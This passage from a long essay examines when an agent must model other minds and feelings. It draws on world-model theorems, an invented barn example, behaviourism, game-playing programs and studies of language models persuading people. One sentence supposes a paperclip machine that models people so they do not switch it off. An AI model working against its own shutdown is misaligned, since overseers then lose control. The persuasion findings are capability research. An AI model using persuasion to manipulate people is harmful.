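The agent and its environment each have a state, which changes step by step. An observer decides which combinations of these states are good. The agent counts as a good regulator if there is some collection of good combinations that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then attribute to each of the agent's states a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that collection. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently, meaning that after each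 action and sensor reading, the new belief allows for every possibility that the old belief and the reading left open. They also prove the converse, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when it can be interpreted in this way.

For example, if a working thermostat has the heating on only when the bedroom is between 18 and 19 degrees, an observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the temperature is in that range. If the environment also includes a sleeper who never feels cold above 18 degrees, the same theorem lets the observer credit the thermostat with the belief that she isn't cold. Nothing inside the thermostat has changed, and few people would conclude that it represents her comfort.

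Virgo and colleagues accept that some models are trivial in this way. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it can never change. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. They do not offer a measure of how trivial a model is, and they reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer should always start by building a model. Virgo and colleagues' theorem applies to every good regulator but barely constrains what happens inside it.

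### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues try to show that capable agents have learned something true about their environment. This is a stronger claim than saying that an observer can find beliefs and goals that fit their behaviour, which is possible even for an agent acting at random.

Richens and colleagues call what a successful agent must have learned a world model. They use the term strictly, for an approximate list of transition probabilities, which give the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. Zhu (2026) warns in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people use the term loosely, for anything from a learned simulator to a system that generates future observations and actions together.

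Their Theorem 1 assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its probabilities don't change over time, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the complete state at every step and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. The theorem then gives a limit on the error:

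|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. P̂ is the estimate of P extracted from the agent's choices. The number n, which must be greater than 1, is the length of the longest sequence of sub-goals that the agent can handle competently. Here, "competently" means that for every goal up to this length, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and a perfect agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this agent succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time.

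For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 sub-goals, and at most about 0.033 if it can handle 501. A much less reliable agent can still have to represent the transition just as accurately if its goals are long enough. With δ = 0.9, the error is at most about 0.033 at 4,501 sub-goals.

The proof works by offering the agent pairs of goals and seeing which one it pursues. Suppose that when a machine whistles, a dog in its basket comes with probability 0.3. With its first action, the machine must choose between two goals for ten whistles from the basket, that the dog comes at most r times or that it comes more than r times. When r is 2, the machine should choose "more than twice", which has a probability of 0.62. When r is 3, it should switch to "at most three times", which has a probability of 0.65. The switch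 at 3 suggests, from the machine's choices alone, that the dog comes about three times in ten. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state produces the whole world model. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less accurate.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this procedure on agents with different amounts of experience in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee applied to none of them. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the strictest form of the competence assumption, at least in a small artificial world.

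### What Theorem 1 leaves out

The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues add that it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense.

The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. Suppose an action sends a horse into a panic once in a thousand times. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and n = 501, the error limit is about 0.002, twice the probability of the panic. The agent could meet the theorem's conditions even if it chose as though the panic were impossible. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, so it doesn't cover a world in which the horse can die.

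For questions about feelings, the theorem's most important assumption is that the list of states is given and the agent can see which one it is in. Suppose the list describes only where a dog is and how it is standing. If those facts fix the probabilities of what the dog does next, the theorem implies that a capable agent has learned those probabilities, and so has a model of the dog's behaviour. If a frightened dog and a calm one can stand in the same place and the same way but then behave differently, the list is incomplete, and the theorem doesn't apply unless the list also includes fear.

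The theorem does not apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent, whose goals must come true immediately after its first action, need not reveal anything about the size of any transition probability. If a machine's goal is for the dog to come on the next move, it needs to represent only that offering a treat works better than whistling. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3 or 0.02 and 0.01. An agent planning a sequence may have to compare one difficult step with several easy ones, which requires more than a ranking of actions.

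Even an agent with a perfect world model may not know what causes what. Suppose that a dog's fear and its racing heart always occur together. An agent can achieve every goal in that environment without knowing which causes the other. But if a vet then gives the dog a drug that slows its heart and leaves it just as frightened, an agent that treats a slow heartbeat as a sign of calm will mistake the frightened dog for a calm one. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this sort must have learned a causal model. That result comes closer to showing that an agent needs a functional model of fear, because a functional state is defined by its causes and effects.

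### States the agent cannot see

Fear is usually hidden, so a theorem about agents that see their whole environment has limited use here. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes choose at random.

Random choice makes the extraction harder. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin whenever it had to choose between two goals, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5, and his error limit is looser than the one in Theorem 1. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, it is about 0.12, compared with about 0.075.

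The extension to hidden states implies that a machine may need the right probability for something it never observes, a consequence Cifuentes calls counterintuitive. A machine might play music into a closed kennel and receive no information about the dog inside. Its first action again settles which of two goals it has, that the dog is frightened after at most three of the next ten bursts of music or that it is frightened after more than three. To choose well, the machine must have the right probability that the music frightens the dog, although it will never find out whether it succeeded. The theorem does not explain where the machine got this probability. Presumably its designers supplied it, or the machine learned it from dogs it could see.

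All this depends on stating the goals in terms of the hidden states. If the machine's goals concern only its own sensor readings, and those readings never change, it can achieve its goals perfectly without representing anything about the dog. Cifuentes leaves open how much of the environment an agent has to represent when its goals concern observations that do vary. He also warns that his theorem might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly, because his proof relies on the agent wandering at random for as long as necessary.

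A machine whose goal is to keep a dog calm may have to represent a good deal about the dog's fear that it can't observe. If the goal is for the kennel camera to show no movement, the machine needs to represent fear only to the extent that fear affects the picture.

### What an agent with one task can leave out

Theorem 1 is strong largely because it assumes an agent can achieve a wide range of goals, including some that few machines ever face, such as making a dog come at most three times out of ten. The proof needs only a fairly small set of goals, but that set includes goals that test each transition. An agent has to know the transitions to pass all those tests, but it may not need to know them if it has one fixed task.

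Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring high reward over time. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect from there, usually with later rewards counting for less. To work out values, the agent starts from a guess v and repeatedly replaces the value of each state s with

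E[ r + γv(s′) ]

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards, and E is the average over possible outcomes. The calculation uses the agent's model only to predict r and s′.

Two models are value equivalent, for given sets of policies and guesses v, if this calculation always gives the same result with either one. They can differ in every other way. As one adds policies and guesses, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, and when the sets include every possible policy and guess, only the true model is left.

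Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use it for predictions that affect value. They compared this approach with the usual one, predicting the next state as accurately as possible, on small test problems such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained for value led to better behaviour, especially when the models had little capacity.

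In the follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues weaken the requirement further, so that a model need only give the correct final value of each policy. The model can be completely wrong about how part of the state changes if that part never affects the value of any policy, like the background of an image in a game. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the correct value for every policy, the best policy according to the model is also the best one in reality. They argue that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learns in roughly this way. When they changed it to follow the principle more closely, its performance on Atari games improved slightly.

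None of this contradicts Theorem 1. An agent that has to be ready for many goals can safely ignore very little, while an agent with a single goal can ignore whatever makes no difference to that goal. Even a single goal may require a detailed model, though. For example, a machine that makes paperclips needs one if frightened people might switch it off.

### A barn controller

An invented example shows how an agent's model can include or omit fear. A controller chooses between rough and gentle handling for animals arriving at a barn. An animal that is calm after handling later yields produce worth 25, and a frightened one yields produce worth 20. Rough handling costs 1 per animal, and gentle handling costs 3 because it takes longer. Rough handling frightens a calm animal with probability 0.6, and gentle handling does so with probability 0.1. An animal that arrives frightened stays frightened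 either way.

| | Rough handling | Gentle handling |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives calm | 0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 20 − 1 = 21 | 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 20 − 3 = 21.5 |
| Arrives frightened | 20 − 1 = 19 | 20 − 3 = 17 |

If half the animals arrive frightened, a controller that always handles them roughly earns an average of 20 per animal, and one that always handles them gently earns 19.25. A controller that can tell which animals are frightened earns 20.25, by treating the calm ones gently and the frightened ones roughly. The controller therefore needs a model of fear to get the best result, as long as detecting fear costs less than 0.25 per animal. If detection costs more, the controller does better to treat every animal roughly.

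The controller doesn't need to be certain whether a particular animal is frightened. Gentle handling gains 0.5 when the animal is calm and loses 2 when it is frightened, so the expected gain and loss balance when p, the probability that it is frightened, is 0.2. As in the clinic, the controller has to store only whether p is above or below this threshold.

The better-informed controller represents fear, but it uses that information to identify the animals on which gentle handling would waste money. It is therefore no kinder in any ordinary sense. Even when it works well, it would disappoint a farmer who wanted the frightened animals to have an easier time.

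Now suppose that fear doesn't affect yield, so every animal is worth 25. Rough handling then earns 24 and gentle handling 22, whether the animal arrives calm or frightened. Fear is now a variable that Grimm and colleagues allow a model to get completely wrong. The controller's model could predict that rough handling soothes the animals, and the controller would still choose the most profitable policy. The animals would be just as frightened as they were when fear reduced the yield.

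The variable becomes relevant again if the goal changes. Suppose every yield stays at 25, but the controller counts each animal that ends up frightened as a loss of *w*. For an animal that arrives calm, rough handling is worth 24 − 0.6*w* and gentle handling 22 − 0.1*w*. Gentle handling is worth more when *w* is above 4.

A controller that can't tell calm animals from frightened ones needs a much larger *w* before it changes its behaviour. If half the animals arrive frightened, treating them all roughly is worth 24 − 0.8*w* on average and treating them all gently is worth 22 − 0.55*w*, so gentle handling wins only when *w* is above 8. Between 4 and 8, the controller handles calm animals gently only if it can recognise them, so it needs both a weight on fear and a way to detect it. At *w* = 6, a controller leaves 80 per cent of the animals frightened without a detector and 55 per cent with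 one.

Even with a very large *w*, the controller handles the frightened arrivals roughly. Its model has only two levels of fear, so it can't represent an already frightened animal becoming more frightened, as a real one presumably can. The controller would treat these animals gently only if its model had more levels and its goal penalised the higher ones more heavily.

### Why the theorems are silent on what fear is like

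The barn calculations don't depend on the word "frightened". The barn could receive machines instead of animals, each arriving in state 1 or state 2, with the same yields, costs and probabilities. The controller would still need the same variable for the same reasons, and it would make the same choices.

The repaired good regulator theorem distinguishes states by which action is best in them. Richens and colleagues' theorem distinguishes them by how likely each is to follow another, and Grimm and colleagues' by the rewards they lead to. If two worlds matched in all these respects and differed only in how the animals felt, or in whether they felt anything, the same agents would succeed in both. The argument from causal closure reached a similar conclusion about predicting behaviour. When one of these theorems requires an agent to represent fear, the fear it must represent is a functional state.

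The controller needs only the value of the loss *w*, even if a person chose that value according to how bad the fear feels. Suppose that *w* is 3 for one herd, and that fear in a second herd has the same causes and effects but feels twice as bad. (Functionalists would deny that this is possible.) Somebody who cared about the animals would want *w* to be 6 for the second herd, and the controller would then handle that herd's calm arrivals gently. A controller that used 3 for both herds would handle every animal roughly and still get the best possible score on its own measure, so nobody could tell from its score that the number was wrong.

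## When an agent has to model other minds

A machine that works with animals in a barn or veterinary clinic does better if it represents their fear. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, however, thought that a science of behaviour could do without such inner states. If he was right, a behavioural model should be enough for any optimiser, even one that deals with many feeling beings.

### Skinner's argument and Hempel's answer

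In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), Skinner considers a causal chain in which an animal goes without water, becomes thirsty, and drinks. He argues that if the time without water determines how thirsty the animal is, and its thirst determines how much it drinks, then a psychologist can state a single law relating the time without water to the amount drunk. The psychologist also can't see thirst or change it directly, and has to withhold water to make the animal thirsty, so prediction and control both start from the time without water. Skinner didn't deny that animals get thirsty, but he thought that bringing thirst into the explanation led to "tiresome and exhausting digressions".

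The philosopher Carl Hempel's *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) turned this into a general puzzle about science. Scientists use unobservable things, such as magnetic fields or psychological drives, to connect one set of observations to another. If the unobservables don't connect the observations, they are useless. If they do, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them, so science seems not to need them in either case.

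A theoretical term can sometimes be replaced easily with measurable quantities. A solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's, and "specific gravity" can be replaced with weight divided by volume. Terms for inner states are harder to replace. The psychologist Edward Tolman and his colleagues suggested that a rat "expects food" at a place if, when it is hungry and its usual path is blocked, it takes the path that points straight to the food. But on the standard logical reading of "if", a conditional with a false first half counts as true, so every rat that has never been in the maze also meets the definition. One repair is to apply the definition only to rats that have been tested. That leaves open what the other rats expect, which is awkward for an agent that has to plan for a rat it hasn't tested.

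The logician William Craig had proved that almost any precisely stated theory can be replaced by one that mentions only observable things and has exactly the same observable consequences. Hempel accepts this but advises scientists not to use the replacement. Craig's method turns the observable consequences into separate axioms, and the list of axioms is always infinite. The list resembles the table of every situation that the veterinary machine had no time to fill in, but is even less practical.

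Hempel also argues that the replacement loses some predictions. Suppose a chemist knows that white phosphorus smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oil and ether. Other substances share some of these properties, and observing them doesn't prove that a sample is white phosphorus. The chemist also knows that white phosphorus ignites at 30°C. A sample with all five signs is very probably white phosphorus, so it will probably catch fire on a hot day. But this forecast doesn't follow from the signs by logic alone, and Craig's method keeps only what does. In this example, that leaves only empty logical truths, so the replacement theory gives no forecast.

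Flattened ears, panting, a lowered tail and a refusal to eat are all signs of fear in a dog, though none is conclusive. An observer who infers fear from them can predict that the dog is likely to bite if cornered. A behaviourist could instead use a direct law that dogs with all these signs tend to bite when cornered. That law would work just as well, but someone would first have to corner enough of these dogs to discover it.

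### What an inner variable saves

Skinner's argument leaves out how many observations it takes to find a direct law. With a variable for fear, the veterinary machine already needed many fewer encounters to predict bites alone, and the reduction is greater when fear has several effects. Suppose that six things frighten a dog: raised hands, newspapers, thunder, fireworks, strangers and the vacuum cleaner. When frightened, it may tremble, hide, refuse food, ignore commands or bite. A behavioural model has to learn 30 connections, one from each cause to each response. A model with a variable for fear has to learn only 11, six from the causes to fear and five from fear to the responses.

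The same goes for new causes. If a smoke alarm makes the dog refuse its dinner, an owner who thinks in terms of fear expects it to tremble and hide the next time, while an owner who knows only the direct connections still has four connections to learn.

Using one variable works only if the causes all act through a single state. If the dog hides from thunder but attacks the vacuum cleaner, one variable will give bad predictions, and the owner needs a second variable, such as anger, or some direct connections between causes and behaviours.

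Skinner's advice works best when the observer controls the animal's history and has few causes and responses to track, as in his experiments with rats that pressed levers for food. Shelter staff who have just taken in a stray dog don't know its history. They have to infer its fear from what it is doing now, and use that to predict what it will do next.

### Dennett's Martians

Daniel Dennett argued that even a predictor with perfect physics would miss something if it ignored beliefs and desires. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want in its situation, then expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true.

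In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett imagines Martians who can predict people's movements from physics alone. A Martian and a human watch a woman answer the telephone. She asks her husband whether he is bringing his boss home to dinner within the hour, and tells him to pick up wine. The human predicts that a car will soon pull up with two people and a bottle of wine in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, such as the car's braking at each junction, and the human's quick success looks like magic to it.

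Another of Dennett's examples is a stockbroker who orders 500 shares in General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers and vocal cords will move. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have reacted the same way. Dennett says Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern in the world. In "Real Patterns" (1991), he counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every bit.

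The Martians' forecasts are still perfect, as one would expect if behaviour is physical. They could even use their physics to simulate every other way of placing the order and find that the market did the same thing each time. They lack only a shortcut, which would be useless to a being with unlimited computing power but very useful to any other. Planning agents need shortcuts more than spectators do, because they have to predict the results of many actions they will never take.

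The intentional stance relies on the target being fairly rational, so it poorly predicts what a panicking person will do. Its success also doesn't show that the target feels anything. Dennett applied it to chess computers, since the easiest way to predict a good one is to suppose that it wants to win and look for its best move.

### Games with and without a safe policy

How much an agent gains from modelling another player depends on the game. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One of them, the matcher, wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If she shows heads with probability *q* and her opponent does so with probability *p*, her average winnings per round are

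(2*q* − 1)(2*p* − 1)

When *q* is 0.5, the matcher's expected payoff is 0 whatever *p* is. A matcher who tosses her coin therefore breaks even on average against any opponent, however well it understands her mind.

If she knows that her opponent shows heads 60 per cent of the time, she can show heads every time and win 0.2 a round on average. But she would need about 100 rounds to tell his habit from an even mix with reasonable confidence, and an opponent who noticed her new policy could switch to tails and take 1 from her every round. She could compromise by showing heads three-quarters of the time, which wins 0.1 a round against his habit and loses at most 0.5 if he switches.

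The figure of 60 per cent is a behavioural model with one number, and adding a variable for his mood might improve it. Suppose he is annoyed half the time, and shows heads in 90 per cent of rounds when he is annoyed and 30 per cent when he isn't, which still averages 60 per cent. If she can recognise his mood, she can show heads when he is annoyed and tails when he isn't, and win 0.6 a round on average. If he is annoyed every morning and calm every afternoon, she can follow Skinner's advice and predict his choices from the time of day. If his mood depends on his sleep, his job and his children, she would do better to judge it from his face.

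In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold 'em over 10,000 hands without studying its opponents. It had learned by playing against copies of itself, without records of human games, and it didn't adjust to the habits of the people at the table. It took into account which cards they might hold and what they might do next, but it used the same model for everybody. No theorem guaranteed that this would work, because the guarantee in matching pennies applies only to two players with directly opposed interests.

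Cooperation is different. Suppose two friends have to meet in one of two cafés but can't contact each other. Each gets 1 if they choose the same café and 0 if they don't. Either can guarantee an average of 0.5 by tossing a coin, but that is half of what each would get if they met. With ten cafés, choosing at random guarantees an average of only 0.1. No policy does well with every partner, so to get 1 reliably, each friend needs to know where the other will go.

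Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, and both receive the same reward (*Controllable Complementarity*, 2025). Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a simulated human partner. Agents trained with a model of human play did better, and the same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. The model imitated recorded human games by mapping each situation to the moves people tended to make, and it had no variables for what they believed or wanted.

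An agent can also prepare for many kinds of partner at once. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a test of four agents with 25 users in one Overcooked kitchen. Only the agent trained on a wide range of conventions did better with the users than an expert human partner.

Training an agent with a range of partners fails if the training leaves out something that real partners care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked with tomatoes as well as onions. The human wanted to make tomato soup and fetched only tomatoes, but an agent trained this way kept adding onions, and the mixed soup was worth nothing. The agent could have avoided this by modelling what its partner wanted, but a behavioural rule such as "add whatever your partner is adding" would also have worked.

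Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances, combines competition with cooperation. In 2021 researchers at Facebook trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version, but in the seven-player game it learned to play in a way that was incompatible with agents trained on human games. Cicero, which the same company presented in 2022, learned from human games and conversations. It predicted the other players' moves partly from their messages, and based its own messages on the moves it was planning. Over 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average. These programs show that an agent that has to work with particular people needs to know much more about them than Pluribus did. Even so, Cicero predicted what people would do rather than how they felt.

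### Persuading a target that ignores rhetoric

Persuasion seems to require a model of another mind, since the aim is to change one. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game called MindGames. "Theory of mind" is the ability to understand others' actions in terms of their mental states, and "planning" theory of mind uses that understanding to change those states.

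In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects the same three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target initially prefers a second proposal, and would switch to the third if it learned all four missing facts. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn the other two. A persuader who revealed facts at random would win at most 7.5 per cent of games.

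In the first experiments, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given the information it had. It truthfully answered questions about its information and values, but it volunteered nothing and was unaffected by rhetoric. In one version of the game the persuader could see the target's information and values, and in the other the persuader had to ask about them.

When the target's mental states were visible, OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 per cent of games and people won 22 per cent. When those states were hidden, people won 29 per cent, while o1-preview did not do significantly better than a 10 per cent benchmark for chance. The model could use information about a mind when it was shown, but was poor at getting it for itself.

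The follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), tested a newer model, o3, and then replaced the program with human targets. In one experiment the targets played a role with assigned values, and in another they used their own values. The table gives the percentage of games each kind of persuader won.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders | o3 |
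|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Visible | 22 | 65 |
| Rational program | Hidden | 29 | 6 |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 35 | 66 |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 34 | 51 |
| People with their own values | Visible | 54 | 94 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 37 | 43 |

When the target was the program and its states were hidden, o3 revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while human persuaders revealed 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions. Revealing a lot is risky in this game because two of the facts ruin the persuader's chances. When the targets were humans playing a role and their states were hidden, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game and still won about half the time. Given the same information, the rational program would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2 per cent of those games.

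Judged by the values assigned to them, the human targets almost never chose a worse proposal than the program would have, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one, so they were not simply gullible. They may have gone along with the persuader when two proposals looked equally good to them, whereas the program always stuck with its first choice. They also volunteered information, so the persuader didn't have to ask for it. When people used their own values, a persuader could win by changing what they cared about.

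The human comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. With human targets, o3's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when the targets' states were visible, and the 94 per cent comes from only 18 games. Moore and colleagues also had to discard more than half of the games with human targets, mostly because a target's first choice didn't match their values. They add that o3 may have failed against the program because it was poor at planning over several steps, or because it couldn't cope with so uncooperative a partner. Since o3 dates from April 2025, more recent models may do better.

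Even so, the contrast between targets makes sense. The right facts to give the program differ from game to game, and extra facts can backfire, so a persuader has to find out what information and preferences the program has in each game. That information matters because it changes the best action, as in the theorems about what an agent must represent. A general approach works on people often enough that a persuader can skip much of this work.

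### Persuading people in general

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a persuader gains from information about its target. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

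Some of the models received the person's initial rating and reasons, and some of these also received nine further facts, such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added only 0.43 points to the change in attitude on average, and never more than 1 point under any method. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made much more difference, producing an average change of 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences and listens to them, both depend more on the listener and did worse than the simple instruction.

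One training method used a separate model of the audience, which learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, it picked the best of at least 12 possible replies, and this made open-source models 2.32 points more persuasive. It was designed as a behavioural model, because it predicted a change in a rating from the text of a conversation, though it might also have learned something about people's beliefs.

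Conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Part of the gain may have come from the model responding to what people said, but a conversation can also include many more facts.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts the 2025 result with a study by Matz and colleagues, in which AI messages tailored to readers' psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones.

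*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI changed people's attitudes by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The typical canvasser had already held about 10,000 persuasive conversations. If reading the audience well were the main skill in persuasion, these experienced humans should have had an advantage over AI.

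AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it and studied what it would have said in their place. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation, but it fits the result of limiting the AI's length and speed.

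In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. People who talked to the slowed-down AI rated how well understood they felt 6.8 points lower, out of 100, than those who talked to the normal version. The gap was larger, at 11.8 points, for their ratings of both how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned.

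The AI may still have known a good deal about what convinces people in general, because language models learn from a great deal of human writing, much of it meant to persuade. The experiments suggest that knowing about a particular stranger adds little to this when the goal is to move an attitude by a few points in about a quarter of an hour. But when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. So a persuader that needed someone to hold a view for years might have to know much more about them.

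In the last of the 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. Claude was told to explain what a donation would achieve, but participants also rated it more empathetic than the canvassers.

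## Predicting feelings without having them

Someone who has never felt pain can't predict whether a friend with a toothache will come to dinner by imagining the toothache, and so might guess wrong more often. Researchers have tested people who have never felt pain, people who have never seen a colour, and language models, which may not feel anything.

### Judging injuries without having felt pain

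*Is Pain the Price of Empathy?* (Danziger, Prkachin and Willer, 2006) compared twelve people born without the ability to feel pain with people who feel it normally. When the researchers described painful situations and asked how much each situation would hurt, the patients' ratings were no different from the other group's. The two groups were also about equally likely to see pain in a face.

The participants then watched video clips of people getting hurt, without seeing or hearing how the victims reacted. Here the patients gave lower ratings than the other group and varied more from one another. They also found the clips less unpleasant to watch.

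A patient who hears about a burn can remember what other people have said about burns, and a grimace is evidence from someone who feels pain. The silent clips showed only the injury. Patients who scored higher for emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, but this link didn't appear in the other group. Perhaps the more empathetic patients had paid closer attention over the years to what hurts other people.

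Twelve patients is a small sample, though the condition is very rare. Danziger and colleagues compared the patients' ratings with those of other observers, not with what the victims felt, so they found disagreement rather than error. It seems reasonable to treat the disagreement as the patients' error, since the other observers could draw on injuries of their own. The patients had presumably had other unpleasant feelings, such as grief and nausea, so they had experienced something like the suffering they were judging.

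### Colour without sight

*Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that adults born blind were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations of why. They also made the same kinds of inference about objects the researchers had invented. These findings are close to the reverse of what the philosopher John Locke believed, which was that a person born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow but could never understand colour.

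An earlier study, *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), compared 20 people born blind with sighted people. The groups largely agreed about animals' size, shape and skin texture, and disagreed most about colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so this disagreement would be odd if blind people learned about appearance from descriptions. The blind participants seemed to infer much of what they knew about an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it was, for example by supposing that bats have the texture of mice and the shape of birds.

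The blind participants made mistakes about ordinary facts, which anybody could have corrected by telling them, for example, that bananas are yellow. In this they and the other participants in these studies differed from Mary, the colour scientist who knows every physical fact before she sees red. Sight gives people both experiences of colour and thousands of observations of what colour things are, and people born blind miss both. Similarly, people who feel pain collect a lifetime of evidence about which injuries hurt and how much. Neither Danziger's study nor Kim's can separate the effect of lacking the experience from the effect of lacking the evidence, and a machine could make up for the missing evidence with records.

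### Simulation theory

Philosophers call the attribution of mental states to others "mindreading", and they have two main accounts of it. According to theory-theory, people rely on general knowledge of how beliefs, desires and feelings work, which amounts to a functional model. According to simulation theory, a person imagines being in someone else's position, such as having a toothache, lets her own mind react, and attributes the result to the other person. Many philosophers think people do some of each.

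If recognising an emotion depends on simulating it, then somebody who loses the emotion should also get worse at recognising it. Goldman and Sripada (2005), in *Simulationist Models of Face-Based Emotion Recognition*, collected cases that fit. A patient known as S.M., who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to disease, felt remarkably little fear and was bad at recognising frightened faces. N.K., a patient with damage to the insula and nearby areas, felt less disgust than other people and was bad at recognising disgust in faces and voices. Healthy volunteers who took sulpiride, a drug that blocks some effects of dopamine, got worse at recognising anger in particular. (The third case is weaker, since it relies on evidence that dopamine affects aggression in animals.)

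Goldman and Sripada argue that theory-theory gives no reason to expect these pairings, because general knowledge about fear could survive the loss of fear. Much of S.M.'s general knowledge did survive. She could describe situations that frighten people and use the word "fear" correctly, but she had trouble recognising fear in faces.

The main rival explanation is that the amygdala helps produce fear and also directs attention to the eyes, so people who lose it have trouble both feeling fear and recognising it, without either problem causing the other. In 2005 Ralph Adolphs and colleagues found that S.M. hardly looked at people's eyes, which show fear more clearly than the rest of the face. When they told her to look at the eyes, she recognised fear as well as other people did, so she could evidently identify it once she had the right information. She soon stopped looking at the eyes unless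 they reminded her.

S.M. could still feel fear. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that she and two other patients with similar damage had panic attacks when they breathed air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. The eye-gaze result weakens her case as evidence for simulation, though it doesn't explain the case of N.K., who also failed to recognise disgust in voices.

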